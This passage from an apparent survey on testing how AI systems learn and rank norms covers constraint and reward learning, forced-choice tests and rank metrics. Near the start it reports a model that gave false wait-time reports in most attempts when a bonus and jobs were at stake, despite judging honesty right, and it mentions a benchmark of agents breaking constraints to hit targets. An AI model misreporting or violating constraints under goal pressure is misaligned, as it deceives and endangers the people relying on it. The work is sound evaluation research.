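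In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. A bonus for waits below 30 minutes would pay for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When it played Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Without the bonus and the threat to her job, it no longer gave false reports in most attempts.

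In 19% of the scenarios used for the main result, the model usually chose the violation after judging another option to be right, compared with 10% of the twins. The twins are an important control because the model reasoned before giving its verdict but had to choose immediately, which could make its choice differ from its verdict even without temptation. The evidence for the extra violations is borderline, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19 percentage points. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to the options, showed a smaller but clearer effect of about 5 points. The 19% isn't a rate for all scenarios, because Reblitz-Richardson selected those in which the model was at least sometimes tempted.

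*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply once models act as agents. However, Reblitz-Richardson found a gap in only two of five models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one, but Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same base model, did not. The models acted only by choosing a letter from a menu, so those without a gap here might still have one in longer tasks.

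*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents on longer tasks. In its 40 scenarios, an agent works towards a performance target and might break an ethical, legal or safety constraint to reach it. Models often judged their own completed runs to be unethical. But this doesn't show that they would have recognised the problem beforehand, so it is better to ask a model about the options separately, before it carries out any of them.

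Verdict queries alone take less work, and a tester can use them for situations that would be dangerous to stage. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) uses six versions of stories for each of five norms, such as knocking before entering a room. In one version, someone breaks the norm and nobody reacts, while in another, a bystander scolds the person. A model that equates "forbidden" with "punished" would misjudge the version without a reaction.

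GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL correctly answered more than 96% of the questions about the written stories. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had generated the stories. The norms were familiar, so both models could have answered from earlier training without learning anything from the stories. The test also does not show how the models would act.

### Moving a learned norm to another robot

Anwar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to go more than 3 units behind it. Their method and one of the two baselines matched the expert on this original task, so performance there couldn't distinguish the two methods.

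The researchers then gave the learned constraints to a version of the same robot with two legs disabled and to a simple point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving in a circle of radius 10. Only the constraints from their own method let both robots match expert performance. The rival method that had done equally well before now avoided violations only by giving up reward.

The point robot is the weaker test, because its body and its goal both changed. Its state also lacks most of the 113 numbers that describe the four-legged robot, so the researchers relearned the constraint from position alone. Using only position gave the learner much of the answer, since the norm is about position. The robot with disabled legs avoids both problems. Both tests, though, used the rival method's constraints with a training algorithm other than its original one, which may explain some of its decline.

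A learned constraint can also transfer poorly because it contains parts of the original task, a problem Jang and colleagues addressed in 2023. Their method, transferable constraint learning, infers the demonstrators' whole reward and splits it in two. It fits the task part to explain as much of the behaviour as possible and treats the remainder as the constraint. On a new task, the robot combines this constraint with that task's reward.

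In the main simulation of transferable constraint learning, a robot carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The learners watched 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The tests covered 6,000 environments with three kinds of object. Half used start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half used random ones. This design lets evaluators see which change caused a failure. Three rival methods performed similarly when the start and goal were familiar, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. Transferable constraint learning succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs, and its largest lead over the next best method was 72%.

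A separate test supports the explanation about leftover task reward. Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each learned constraint correlated with the true task reward in 100 simple environments. The correlation was close to zero for their method and high for the others. But a person chose which features described the task, which helped separate the task from the constraints. They also demonstrated a real robot arm that carried a T-shaped object after learning with a bar, and that followed walls it had not seen before, but they reported no success rates.

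More recently, *NormGym* has tested language models in unfamiliar places in a similar way.

### Building a set of queries

A tester can build a query set as follows.

1. List the rival explanations that fit the demonstrations, including habits, mild dislikes and norms about other features.
2. Start from a situation in the demonstrations and change one thing, chosen so that at least two explanations predict different answers. Add some changes that should make no difference, such as replacing room 6 with room 9 on trip 5.
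3. Write queries in pairs that lie on either side of the norm's boundary. For the bedroom norm, one query has someone in the room and the other is identical except that the room is empty. For the cleaner's obligation, one has the river 29% polluted and the other 31%.
4. Label every query from the true norm before running any learner. If people have to interpret the norm, have a second person label the queries independently and remove those on which they disagree.
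5. Check that each situation can occur. A planner can search for a run that leads to it. In the example with the key, the robot can never be in the office with the norm already broken, because the run ends as soon as it leaves the building with the key.
6. For each situation, ask for a verdict and observe a choice, and report the two scores separately.

A pair should count as correct only if both answers are correct. A learner that forbids everything gets half of the individual queries right but none of the pairs. A learner that guesses gets half of the individual queries and a quarter of the pairs right.

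If the learner is a language model, the tester should also word the question in several ways when asking for each verdict. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, rewording the question changed OLMo-3's preferred option in 30% of the scenarios examined. A tester who uses only one wording could mistake an unstable verdict for a gap between verdict and choice.

### How few queries can be enough

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study how to test a robot's alignment in as few questions as possible, and call such a test a "driver's test". They define a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. Their proofs assume that the robot maximises some reward function, and that this function and the human's are both weighted sums of the same features.

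Under these assumptions, each preference between two routes rules out some combinations of weights. In one example, a robot crosses an island where the goal has a reward of 50, each white square −1 and each water square −50. One question checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and a second checks that it would rather cross white squares than water. Any robot that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly will act optimally from every square.

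A similar test works in the ten-room house. Suppose a robot values a route at a × payoff, minus b if the route enters an occupied bedroom. If it prefers room 8 (payoff 10) to the detour (4), then a is positive. If it prefers room 7 (8) to room 1 (10), then 8a is greater than 10a − b, so b is greater than 2a. These two answers guarantee the correct route on all five trips, because entering an occupied bedroom never raises the payoff by more than 2 on those trips.

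But the guarantee depends on the robot using the right features. The rule learner and the constraint learner both answer these two questions correctly, but both then enter room 3 on trip 5 because their norms use door colour and room number instead of occupancy.

Brown and colleagues also tried their approach in a driving simulator, building the tests from preferences between pairs of drives. When a simulated person gave the preferences, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them used only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test with 72% accuracy.

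Observing a robot's actions in selected states can't prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random may choose the right action when tested and a wrong one later. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries are enough to check approximate alignment across all environments with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. But each query reveals the robot's whole policy in an environment the tester has designed, which is much more than one observed trip would reveal.

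### Queries far from the demonstrations

Demonstrations provide less guidance as queries become more unusual. Suppose a bedroom is on fire with someone inside. If no recording includes a fire, a learner's answer depends on its designer's default settings or, for a language model, on earlier training. A score based on such queries may therefore measure prior assumptions more than learning from the demonstrations. The labels are also doubtful, because the true norm in the ten-room house, taken literally, forbids the rescue, but the residents would probably want the robot to go in.

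This objection applies mainly to queries that the demonstrations leave undecided. If the demonstrations show people going through room 4, they settle a query about entering room 4 in the same circumstances, even if the trip has a new goal, but not a query about room 3. As with binding and non-binding norms, the tester should score the two kinds of query separately.

The tester can also measure the effect of prior assumptions by running each learner again without the demonstrations. If a learner answers 80% of the unusual queries correctly with demonstrations and 75% without, most of its score comes from its prior assumptions, and the demonstrations added only 5 percentage points. As another control, the tester can use demonstrations that follow a different norm. If the learner gives the same answers after both sets, it has not based them on the demonstrations.

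To choose a robot for a real house, the tester should pick unusual situations that could plausibly arise there and ask the residents how they would want the robot to act in each.

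## Scoring learned priorities when norms conflict

The ten-room house has only one norm, and the robot can keep it on every trip. With more norms, a robot may have to break one. Suppose the house also has a norm against blocking the stairs. A resident needs to get past the robot on the landing, and the only place it can move to is an occupied bedroom. A priority ordering ranks norms to determine which one gives way in such a conflict. Whether a norm should give way to a payoff is a separate question. Alcaraz points out that when a system learns by trial and error, it is unclear whether it favours some norms over others in a conflict, so the tester has to create conflicts and observe what the system does.

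### Extracting a ranking with forced choices

A rule learner can output its priorities explicitly, as a ranked list of rules or a weight for each rule. A reward learner's priorities are the relative sizes of its penalties.

A constraint learner with several norms has a cost function and a limit for each, but these don't rank the norms. If every limit is zero, no policy is acceptable when norms conflict, and the result depends on what the planner does when it finds no solution. Limits above zero don't determine a ranking either. Suppose a robot may break norm A on 10% of trips and norm B on 20%. If 5% of trips force a choice between them, it can break either norm every time. If 25% do, it has to break A on 5% to 10% of all trips and B on 15% to 20%. B then appears to have lower priority, but only because conflicts became more common.

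A tester can get comparable answers from all three kinds of learner by posing forced choices:

1. For each pair of norms, build a situation with exactly two routes. Each route breaks one of the norms once and keeps all the others.
2. Give both routes the same payoff and make their outcomes certain.
3. Record which norm the agent breaks, and count that norm as the lower one.
4. Swap the positions of the routes and repeat. If the agent's choice depends on the position, record a tie.

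With n norms there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so testing five norms takes ten situations. The answers may be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. No ranking fits such answers, but the tester can still score each pair.

The tester should pose these choices only for norms the learner has learned. If the rule learner in the ten-room house had to enter either room 1 or room 3, it would enter room 3 because its rule misses the prohibition on that room, not because it gives that prohibition a low priority. The reward learner would enter room 1 because it subtracts less for room 1 than for room 3, although the true norm treats the two rooms alike.

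### Comparing two rankings

The usual score for two rankings is Kendall's rank correlation, or τ. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

assuming neither ranking has ties. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose the house has five norms, ranked from 1 (highest) to 5. One learner swaps norms 1 and 2, and another swaps norms 4 and 5. Each orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, so both have a τ of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. But if every test case contains one conflict, and norms 1 and 2 conflict in 30% of cases while norms 4 and 5 conflict in 1%, the first learner makes the wrong choice in 30% of cases and the second in 1%.

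A weighted version fixes this. The tester gives each pair a weight, adds up the weights of the correct pairs, subtracts those of the reversed pairs, and divides by the total weight. If each pair's weight is its share of the conflicts, the first learner scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and the second 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

The weights should also reflect how much harm each error does. Suppose the residents rate one violation of each norm at 100, 99, 60, 50 and 5 units of harm. Confusing norms 1 and 2 then adds only 1 unit of harm each time, or 0.30 per test case on average. Confusing norms 4 and 5 adds 45 units each time, or 0.45 per case, so the learner that is wrong less often does more harm. Multiplying each pair's share of conflicts by its difference in harm gives a weight that accounts for both frequency and harm. If the true norm is a strict ranking with no such ratings, the tester can weight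 pairs by frequency alone and separately report errors that involve the top norms.

### When "no ranking" is the right answer

Some norms have no order of priority between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format for self-driving cars that allows this. A rulebook is a set of rules, each of which measures how badly a run violates it, and a set of priorities that may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

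In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car meets an obstacle. Not being blocked has the highest priority and a short path has the lowest. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle lie between them, with no order between the two. The car can squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to keep its distance. Both options rank above stopping behind the obstacle, but neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, for developers to settle later or adapt to local rules.

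A learner that ranks these two rules has added a priority that the true norms don't contain. To score this, a tester can use a version of Kendall's measure for partial orders, which Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMetric*, set out as a distance:

- A pair adds 0 if both orders rank it the same way or both leave it unranked.
- A pair adds 1 if the orders rank it in opposite ways.
- A pair adds p, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1, if only one of them ranks it.

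Suppose the true order ranks nine of the ten pairs and leaves norms 4 and 5 unranked. With p = 0.5, a learner that gets the nine right but also ranks norms 4 and 5 has a distance of 0.5. A learner that ranks nothing has a distance of 4.5, and one that ranks at random has an average distance of 5. For each pair that the true order ranks, leaving the pair unranked adds 0.5 to the distance, and so does guessing, on average. With a higher p, guessing would add less than leaving the pair unranked.

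Forced choices alone can't show that a learner has left two norms unranked, because the agent always takes one of the two routes. The tester has to read this from the learner's output or let the learner answer "no ranking".

Priorities can also depend on circumstances. A robot's duty to stay out of a bedroom might outrank its duty to deliver medicine by day but not at night. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, express this with statements of the form "if X, then A is better than B, all else being equal". *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies them to norms. In its example, the preference about having a fence depends on whether there is a dog, and another preference depends on whether there is a fence.

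Loreggia and colleagues compare how two CP-nets order complete outcomes, because changing a single statement can reorder many outcomes. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 120 with four yes-or-no features (16 outcomes) to 523,776 with ten (1,024 outcomes). Even deciding whether one outcome ranks above another is computationally hard in general, as *CP-nets* (2011) shows, although efficient methods exist when the dependencies form a tree. Loreggia and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the distance between the two orders directly from the statements, and it was faster and more accurate than the best earlier approximation. They trained and tested it on random CP-nets with three to seven features, so it may do worse on real norms. For a handful of norms, a tester can calculate the distance exactly.

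The learner may also have had no evidence about a pair. Suppose the demonstrations include conflicts only between norms 1 and 2 and between norms 2 and 3. If the demonstrators follow one consistent ranking, the order of norms 1 and 3 follows from these two pairs. The other seven pairs are open, and the tester should score them separately, as with norms that the evidence could not reveal. "No ranking" is a sensible answer for these pairs, even if the true norms have an order.

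### Many small violations against one grave one

Weights and strict rankings can agree on every pair of norms and still lead to different behaviour. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a driving benchmark, turns priorities into weights by giving each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. Five strictly ranked norms get weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking all of the bottom four adds 15 to the score, less than the 16 for breaking the top one. Because the score counts each broken rule once, however often a run breaks it, the weights reproduce the strict ranking exactly.

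Weights stop reproducing a strict ranking if every violation counts. Suppose the top norm, "do not enter occupied bedrooms", has a weight of 16 and the bottom one, "close doors behind you", has a weight of 1. A robot can either enter an occupied bedroom once, for a penalty of 16, or leave 20 doors open, for a penalty of 20. If it minimises the weighted total, it enters the bedroom. Under the strict ranking, it would leave the doors open even if there were 1,000 of them.

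Both robots give the same answers to all ten forced choices, so their τ is 1. To tell them apart, the tester has to set one grave violation against a growing number of minor ones (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The robot with weights switches its choice somewhere between 8 and 32 minor violations. The test can stop once the count passes the largest number of minor violations that could occur in use.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, describe a program that learns several reward functions in order of priority. A lower-priority function matters only when two options differ by less than a learned threshold on every higher one. From about 2.45 million comparisons implied by past liver transplant allocations in the United States, the program learned that a patient's need (how few days they would survive without a transplant) comes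 first and the expected benefit (the extra days a transplant would bring) comes second.

A standard method that learns a single reward gave need a weight of 0.0137 per day and benefit 0.0086. Under those weights, about 104 extra days of benefit make up for a 65-day difference in need. Under the ordered rewards, almost no benefit can make up for a difference in need above 65 days. The ordered rewards fit the practice of offering organs to the sickest patients first, but no true ranking was known to score them against.

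Hüyük and colleagues had a true ranking in a simulation of cancer treatment. The main aim was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold, and the secondary aim was to shrink the tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, their program predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single reward learned from the same comparisons. The test favoured their program because the simulated preferences came from the same kind of model that it fits, and the gap is modest given that advantage. A strict ranking and a good set of weights may agree on most comparisons, so prediction accuracy on ordinary pairs is a weak test of priorities.

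### Recovering weights from behaviour in conflicts

Few studies score learned priorities against known ones. The most direct is Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018). It builds on a planner from their *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), which handles conflicting temporal-logic norms but needs a designer to supply each norm's weight. The penalty for breaking a norm is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from the run to make it comply, with later steps counting for less. The planner minimises the weighted sum of these penalties.

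The inverse program takes the norms as input and learns the weights. It calculates how an agent with the current weights would act, then adjusts the weights to bring that behaviour closer to the demonstrations.

In the test, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 3-by-3 grid. One norm requires it to be in the top-left cell at all times, and another forbids the cell in between. Moves fail 20% of the time. The candidate norms also include two false ones, the opposites of the true norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights for each of the four patterns of behaviour that the planner can produce.

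| Demonstrated behaviour | True weights (reach the good cell, avoid the bad cell) | Learned weights | True ratio | Learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Goes through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Goes round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 15.7 | no finite ratio |

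The ratio is the second weight divided by the first. Behaviour changes at ratios of about 1.82, 9.5 and 14, and every learned ratio falls in the correct range. In the first three cases, the learned weights also reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the last, the program gives a weight of 0.066 to the false norm of avoiding the good cell, and the learned policy is wrong in some cells.

Rank correlation would be a poor score for these results. The true ranking is the same in the last three rows, so a learner that confused those rows would take the wrong route but still put the two true norms in the right order. In the first row, the true weights are equal and the learned ones are not, so a rank-based score would count an error even though the behaviour is right. When the true priorities are weights, the tester should therefore also check the weight ratios against the points where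 behaviour changes.

The evidence comes only from one tiny grid, and the demonstrations came from the same planner that the learner assumes. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical for real systems. They suggest that a learner could pose new dilemmas to the demonstrator to get evidence about pairs of norms that had never conflicted.

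### Testing priorities against people's judgements

When there is no built-in true ranking, a tester can use people's choices instead. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked 65 people which of two simulated drives through the same traffic scene was more reasonable. The data cover 92 scenes and 1,682 pairs. They compared the answers with a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data, so the study tested handwritten priorities rather than learned ones.

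The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked and matched the majority view on 78.9% of the others. The typical participant agreed with that view 84.1% of the time, so a score near 100% was not realistic. Participants split 60–40 or closer on 180 pairs, for which "no ranking" may be the best answer, but the scoring required a winner for every pair. Conversely, the rulebook did not rank passing too close on the left against passing too close on the right, though 11 of 14 people preferred the same drive in one such pair.

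The score is also a weak test of how a rulebook ranks the most serious rules, because most violations in the data involved distance from other vehicles or staying in lane, and collisions were much rarer. A rulebook could rank collisions wrongly and still lose few points.

On the same data, Chang and colleagues' rulebook scored 80.9%, and a random forest trained on people's answers scored 82.3%. When Chang and colleagues chose a separate order of priorities for each scene, agreement rose to about 86%. In one scene, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the standard order, swerving to keep a distance ranked higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Some of the overall gain may be overfitting, since each scene had 24 possible orders and only about 18 pairs.

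People also differ in their priorities. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) examines conflicts between commitments to share or withhold someone's location. In its study of 396 people, information about each user's values helped predict which commitment that user wanted to keep, as did how recent each commitment was. A tester who scores a household robot against the average resident's priorities could penalise it for correctly learning what one resident wants.

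Even with the priorities fixed, the score depends on how the tester measures violations. Chang and colleagues changed how their program classifies another vehicle as in front of the car or beside it. The preferred drive changed in only 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251. Two rulebooks can therefore produce the same choice in nearly every pair through different rules, so the tester should record the deciding rule along with the choice.

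## How the choice of score changes which method wins

The table shows that the best learner in the ten-room house depends on the score used. For F1, any subtraction from the reward counts as a ban, and regret is the average per trip.

| Score | Rule learner | Constraint learner | Reward learner | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on forbidden rooms | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 | reward |
| Recall on binding norms | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | rule, reward |
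| Violation rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | rule |
| Over-restriction, by trips | 50% | 0% | 0% | constraint, reward |
| Mean payoff | 6.5 | 9.5 | 10 | reward |
| Joint success | 100% | 75% | 50% | rule |
| Regret, price of 1 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0 | reward |
| Regret, price of 5 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | constraint |
| Regret, price of 20 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 9.25 | rule |
| Regret, price of 5, with trip 5 added | 3.00 | 1.60 | 1.40 | reward |

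Averaging the ranks on F1, violation rate and regret at a price of 5 doesn't produce a winner, because each learner comes first once, second once and last once, for an average rank of 2. A majority vote doesn't produce one either, because the rule learner beats the constraint learner on two of these scores, the constraint learner beats the reward learner on two, and the reward learner beats the rule learner on two. Any fourth score breaks the tie. Joint success puts the rule learner ahead and mean payoff puts the reward learner ahead, so a tester who chooses the fourth score after seeing the results is also choosing the winner.

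### What causes the reversals

The reward learner ranks first on F1 but last on violation rate because F1 doesn't measure the size of its subtractions. They are for the right rooms but are too small to change the robot's routes. If the planner treated every subtraction as a ban, the same learned numbers would produce the same routes as the true norm, with no violations and no regret. The reward learner's last place on violation rate therefore depends on how the planner uses those numbers.

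The rule learner wrongly bans rooms 4 and 5 and fails to ban room 3. These three classification errors don't affect its violation rate on the four trips, because the wrong bans only cause detours and no trip offers a route through room 3.

The constraint learner's lead on regret depends on the price. For a price p of at least 2, the total regret over the four trips is

- rule learner: 11, because its two detours lose 5 and 6
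- constraint learner: p − 1, because it breaks the norm once and gains 1 by doing so
- reward learner: 2p − 3, because it breaks the norm twice and gains 3.

At a penalty of 5, the totals are 11, 4 and 7. The constraint learner leads at penalties from 2 to 12, but only if the test omits room 3. Trip 5 adds 4 to the constraint learner's total and nothing to the reward learner's.

Published comparisons can reverse for the same reasons. In *NormGym*, for example, the ranking of two language models reversed between task success and joint success. The methods compared also differ in the information they were given and in how their output was passed to a planner, which makes the cause of a reversal harder to identify.

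### Demonstrators with a norm and demonstrators with a reward

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compare reward learning with norm inference, their term for learning temporal-logic formulas from behaviour. They argue that norm inference is safer when the demonstrator's motivation is unknown, because a reward learner may be unable to represent a norm the demonstrator follows, while a formula may still describe purely reward-driven behaviour well.

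The paper's test of reward learning uses a caregiving robot that must give care if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, and otherwise does nothing. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care on the previous step, so there are six states. A planner that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard reward learner then inferred a reward from them, and its policy produced another 30 runs of 30 steps each.

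Kasenberg and colleagues repeated this 500 times. In every trial, the reward learner's policy took the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps, compared with about 50% for choosing by coin toss.

They attribute the failure to memory, because the right action depends on the last signal, which the state usually doesn't contain, while the best policy for an ordinary reward function depends only on the present state. But this explanation doesn't quite fit the task, because the state does record the robot's last action. A robot can obey a signal when there is one and otherwise repeat its last action. This policy uses only the present state and is correct from the first signal onwards. It is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 for each step that follows it and 0 for any other step.

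The reward learner could not find such a reward because it used each of the six states as a feature, so it could value states but not actions within them. The robot's action determines whether the next state records care, and the next signal is random. Whichever action leads to the better states is therefore better everywhere, so the learner can only favour always giving care or never giving it. Either policy is wrong about half the time, which matches the results. The experiment is good evidence that a restricted reward format can prevent a learner from representing a norm, but weak evidence about memory. Removing the robot's last action from the state would test memory better.

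Kasenberg and colleagues concede that a designer could handle this case by adding the person's current preference to the state. But they argue that neither the designer nor the learner knows in advance which parts of the past an unknown norm will depend on, and that knowing this would be almost the same as knowing the norm. Storing the entire past would cover every case, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice. A program could also learn what to store. Norm inference does this when it turns a candidate formula into an automaton, and they accept that a recurrent neural network might do it too, although the result would be harder to interpret.

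This reply is reasonable for a robot that will meet many unknown norms. But norm inference still depends on the designer's choices, because the program needs propositions such as "consent given". Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that reward learners need features as well.

The researchers did not run norm inference on the consent task. The method's language includes a formula for the consent norm, so it could find the norm in principle, but they expected the search to take a long time because the formula is complex.

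The paper does test the method on demonstrators with no norm. In a 4-by-4 grid, each cell had a random reward, and moves went in the wrong direction 20% of the time. An agent that maximised this reward gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. The program searched for short formulas that the demonstrations violated much less than random behaviour would, and kept each formula unless another was better on both counts. A planner then produced a policy for following each formula. Over 50 trials, many of these policies earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The paper plots these results but gives no average or success rate, and a trial that produced several formulas appears as several points.

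| | Demonstrator follows a norm | Demonstrator pursues a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | wrong on 30–70% of steps | not run; assumed to work |
| Norm inference | not run on the consent task | often close to the demonstrator's reward |

No column contains results for both methods. The two experiments also use different scores, wrong steps in one and reward in the other. The study therefore supports the claims that this reward learner failed on this norm and that formulas can describe some reward-driven behaviour, but it doesn't show that either method beats the other.

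### Inverse logic-constraint learning against five rivals

Cho and colleagues did run rival methods on the same demonstrations. They tested their rule learner, inverse logic-constraint learning, on four norms. Two were the norm about red, blue and green regions and the peg task. The third required a robot to visit red, green and blue regions in that order, and the fourth required a roller to press on a surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere.

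Three of the five competing methods, including Jang and colleagues' transferable constraint learning, learn costs for single steps. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, learn rewards and divide a task into stages. The methods learned each navigation norm from 20 demonstrations and each of the other norms from 100.

The rule learner had the lowest violation rate on all four norms in the training environments. On the norm about red, blue and green regions, its rate was at most 32.5%, which the paper reports as 50.4% lower than that of Hier-AIRL, the best rival. Hier-AIRL's rate was therefore about 66% if the 50.4% is a relative reduction, or 83% if it is in percentage points.

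Ranking the methods by reward would have given a different order. Two of the cost learners earned high rewards on the wiping and peg tasks by ignoring the norm. Hier-AIRL broke the wiping norm in 21% of runs, fewer than any other rival, but earned little reward.

In new environments, the reward learners, like the cost learners, broke the norms in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task. Reward learners that work in stages can keep track of some of the past, so their failures suggest that some memory isn't enough. But only the rule learner received the automaton's memory as part of its state. Testing the cost learners with that memory would show how much of the gap comes from their output format.

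The methods were also given different information. All of them received the same features related to the true norms, but only the rule learner and the cost learners received the task reward directly. The reward learners had to infer it, with help from extra features related to it. Having to infer the reward may partly explain why they earned the least on most tasks.

The rule learner had a further advantage because Cho and colleagues wrote every true norm in the language it searches, but it still didn't always recover the norm. They examined one learned rule per task, using only runs that fully obeyed it. None of these runs broke the true wiping norm, but 18.5% broke the true norm about visiting regions in order. Across the four rules, an average of 7.8% of runs broke the true norm, and the mean reward was 86% of the expert's.

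### Can a reward learner do a constraint learner's job?

A fairer comparison would give the reward learner the task reward and let it learn only what to subtract from it, as in the ten-room house. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth tested this design in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and argue that it makes the usual constraint-learning techniques unnecessary.

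A typical constraint learner searches for a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy in nested loops. The cost affects the policy only through r − λc, where r is the reward, so a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner may output any positive multiple of a cost, it can therefore drop λ and learn the scaled cost directly. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the problems with and without λ are then equivalent. They also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the constraint problem if rewards and costs are all weighted sums of the same features.

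This is compatible with Lindner and colleagues' result that no penalty table can enforce certain limits on averages. The equivalence applies to a policy and a penalty that training finds together. In the example with two lifts, training can return the correct random policy and equal penalties, but a new planner given only the penalties may still choose lift A every time.

Hugessen and colleagues compared their method with MECL and GACL on the five robot tasks from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With five random seeds per task, their basic version had a lower violation rate than MECL, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more feasible reward on all four. Most of the improvement came from training the network to avoid penalizing steps the experts took.

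The evidence is weaker on single tasks. On three of the five tasks, at least one version of their method clearly beat MECL on feasible reward with a similar violation rate, but they tried five versions. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both scores. They also left out VICRL, which no rival dominated on four of these five tasks in the original benchmark.

The planner is a bigger problem for the comparison. Their method trained its policies with the SAC algorithm, while MECL used PPO. They tried MECL with SAC under six combinations of learning rates, but it performed poorly, so the effect of the algorithm remains unknown. They acknowledge that they can't conclude reward learning is better in every case, but the results show that a constraint learner's extra complexity needs justification.

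### The same question in a changed environment

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether transfer provides that justification. They compared inverse reward correction, which adds a learned term to the known reward, with constraint inference, which learns a separate cost function and takes the limit on total cost as given.

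In theory, reward correction needs less data than constraint inference. The upper bound on the data needed is larger for constraint inference by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. The real gap may be much smaller, because these are only upper bounds and their constants differ. In the experiments, reward correction did learn faster in the original environments.

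The order reversed when the environment changed. In one worked example, the goal is worth 10 and the learned correction subtracts 3 for entering a forbidden cell. From the cell next to it, entering has a value of 1.9 and going round 2.4, so the agent goes round. If the goal is worth 20 and some moves sometimes fail, entering has a value of 6.8 and going round 4.0, so the agent enters.

Yue and colleagues also trained the methods in one grid with a goal reward of 1, then varied only that reward. Reward correction stayed safe at 1.2 and 1.4 but became unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2, while constraint inference stayed safe throughout. Four larger changes raised the goal's reward to between 2 and 15 and made random moves twice as common. Reward correction broke the norm in all four grids, while constraint inference learned to avoid violations. The methods ranked the same way on a simulated two-legged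 robot after its rewards rose by 10% and its observations became noisy. These experiments used only three seeds, and the robot test used the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method.

Learned costs can also fail when the limit isn't zero. Suppose the true cost of entering a cell is 1, the learned cost is 0.85 and the limit is 0.8. A route that always enters the cell exceeds the limit under either cost. If the route in a new environment enters it only 90% of the time, its learned cost falls to 0.765, within the limit, but its true cost is 0.9. For hard limits, Yue and colleagues prove that an agent using learned costs stays out of forbidden places, but only where breaking the norm would have increased the agent's reward in both environments. The proof therefore wouldn't cover room 3, which the demonstrators had no reason to enter.

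Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method loses nothing in transfer. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the methods use the learned numbers differently. Yue and colleagues add the correction to the new reward at its original size, which in the ten-room house means subtracting 0.5 for room 2. Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned cost as a constraint and finding a new multiplier for each new task, which in the same house means banning room 2.

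If learned costs are converted into constraints with a hard limit of zero, even a tiny stray cost bans a permitted step, so the tester needs a threshold, chosen on separate tasks. A direct test would use one set of learned costs in the new environment both as fixed penalties and as constraints. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest it came from how the planner used the costs rather than from the method that learned them.

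### What to hold equal

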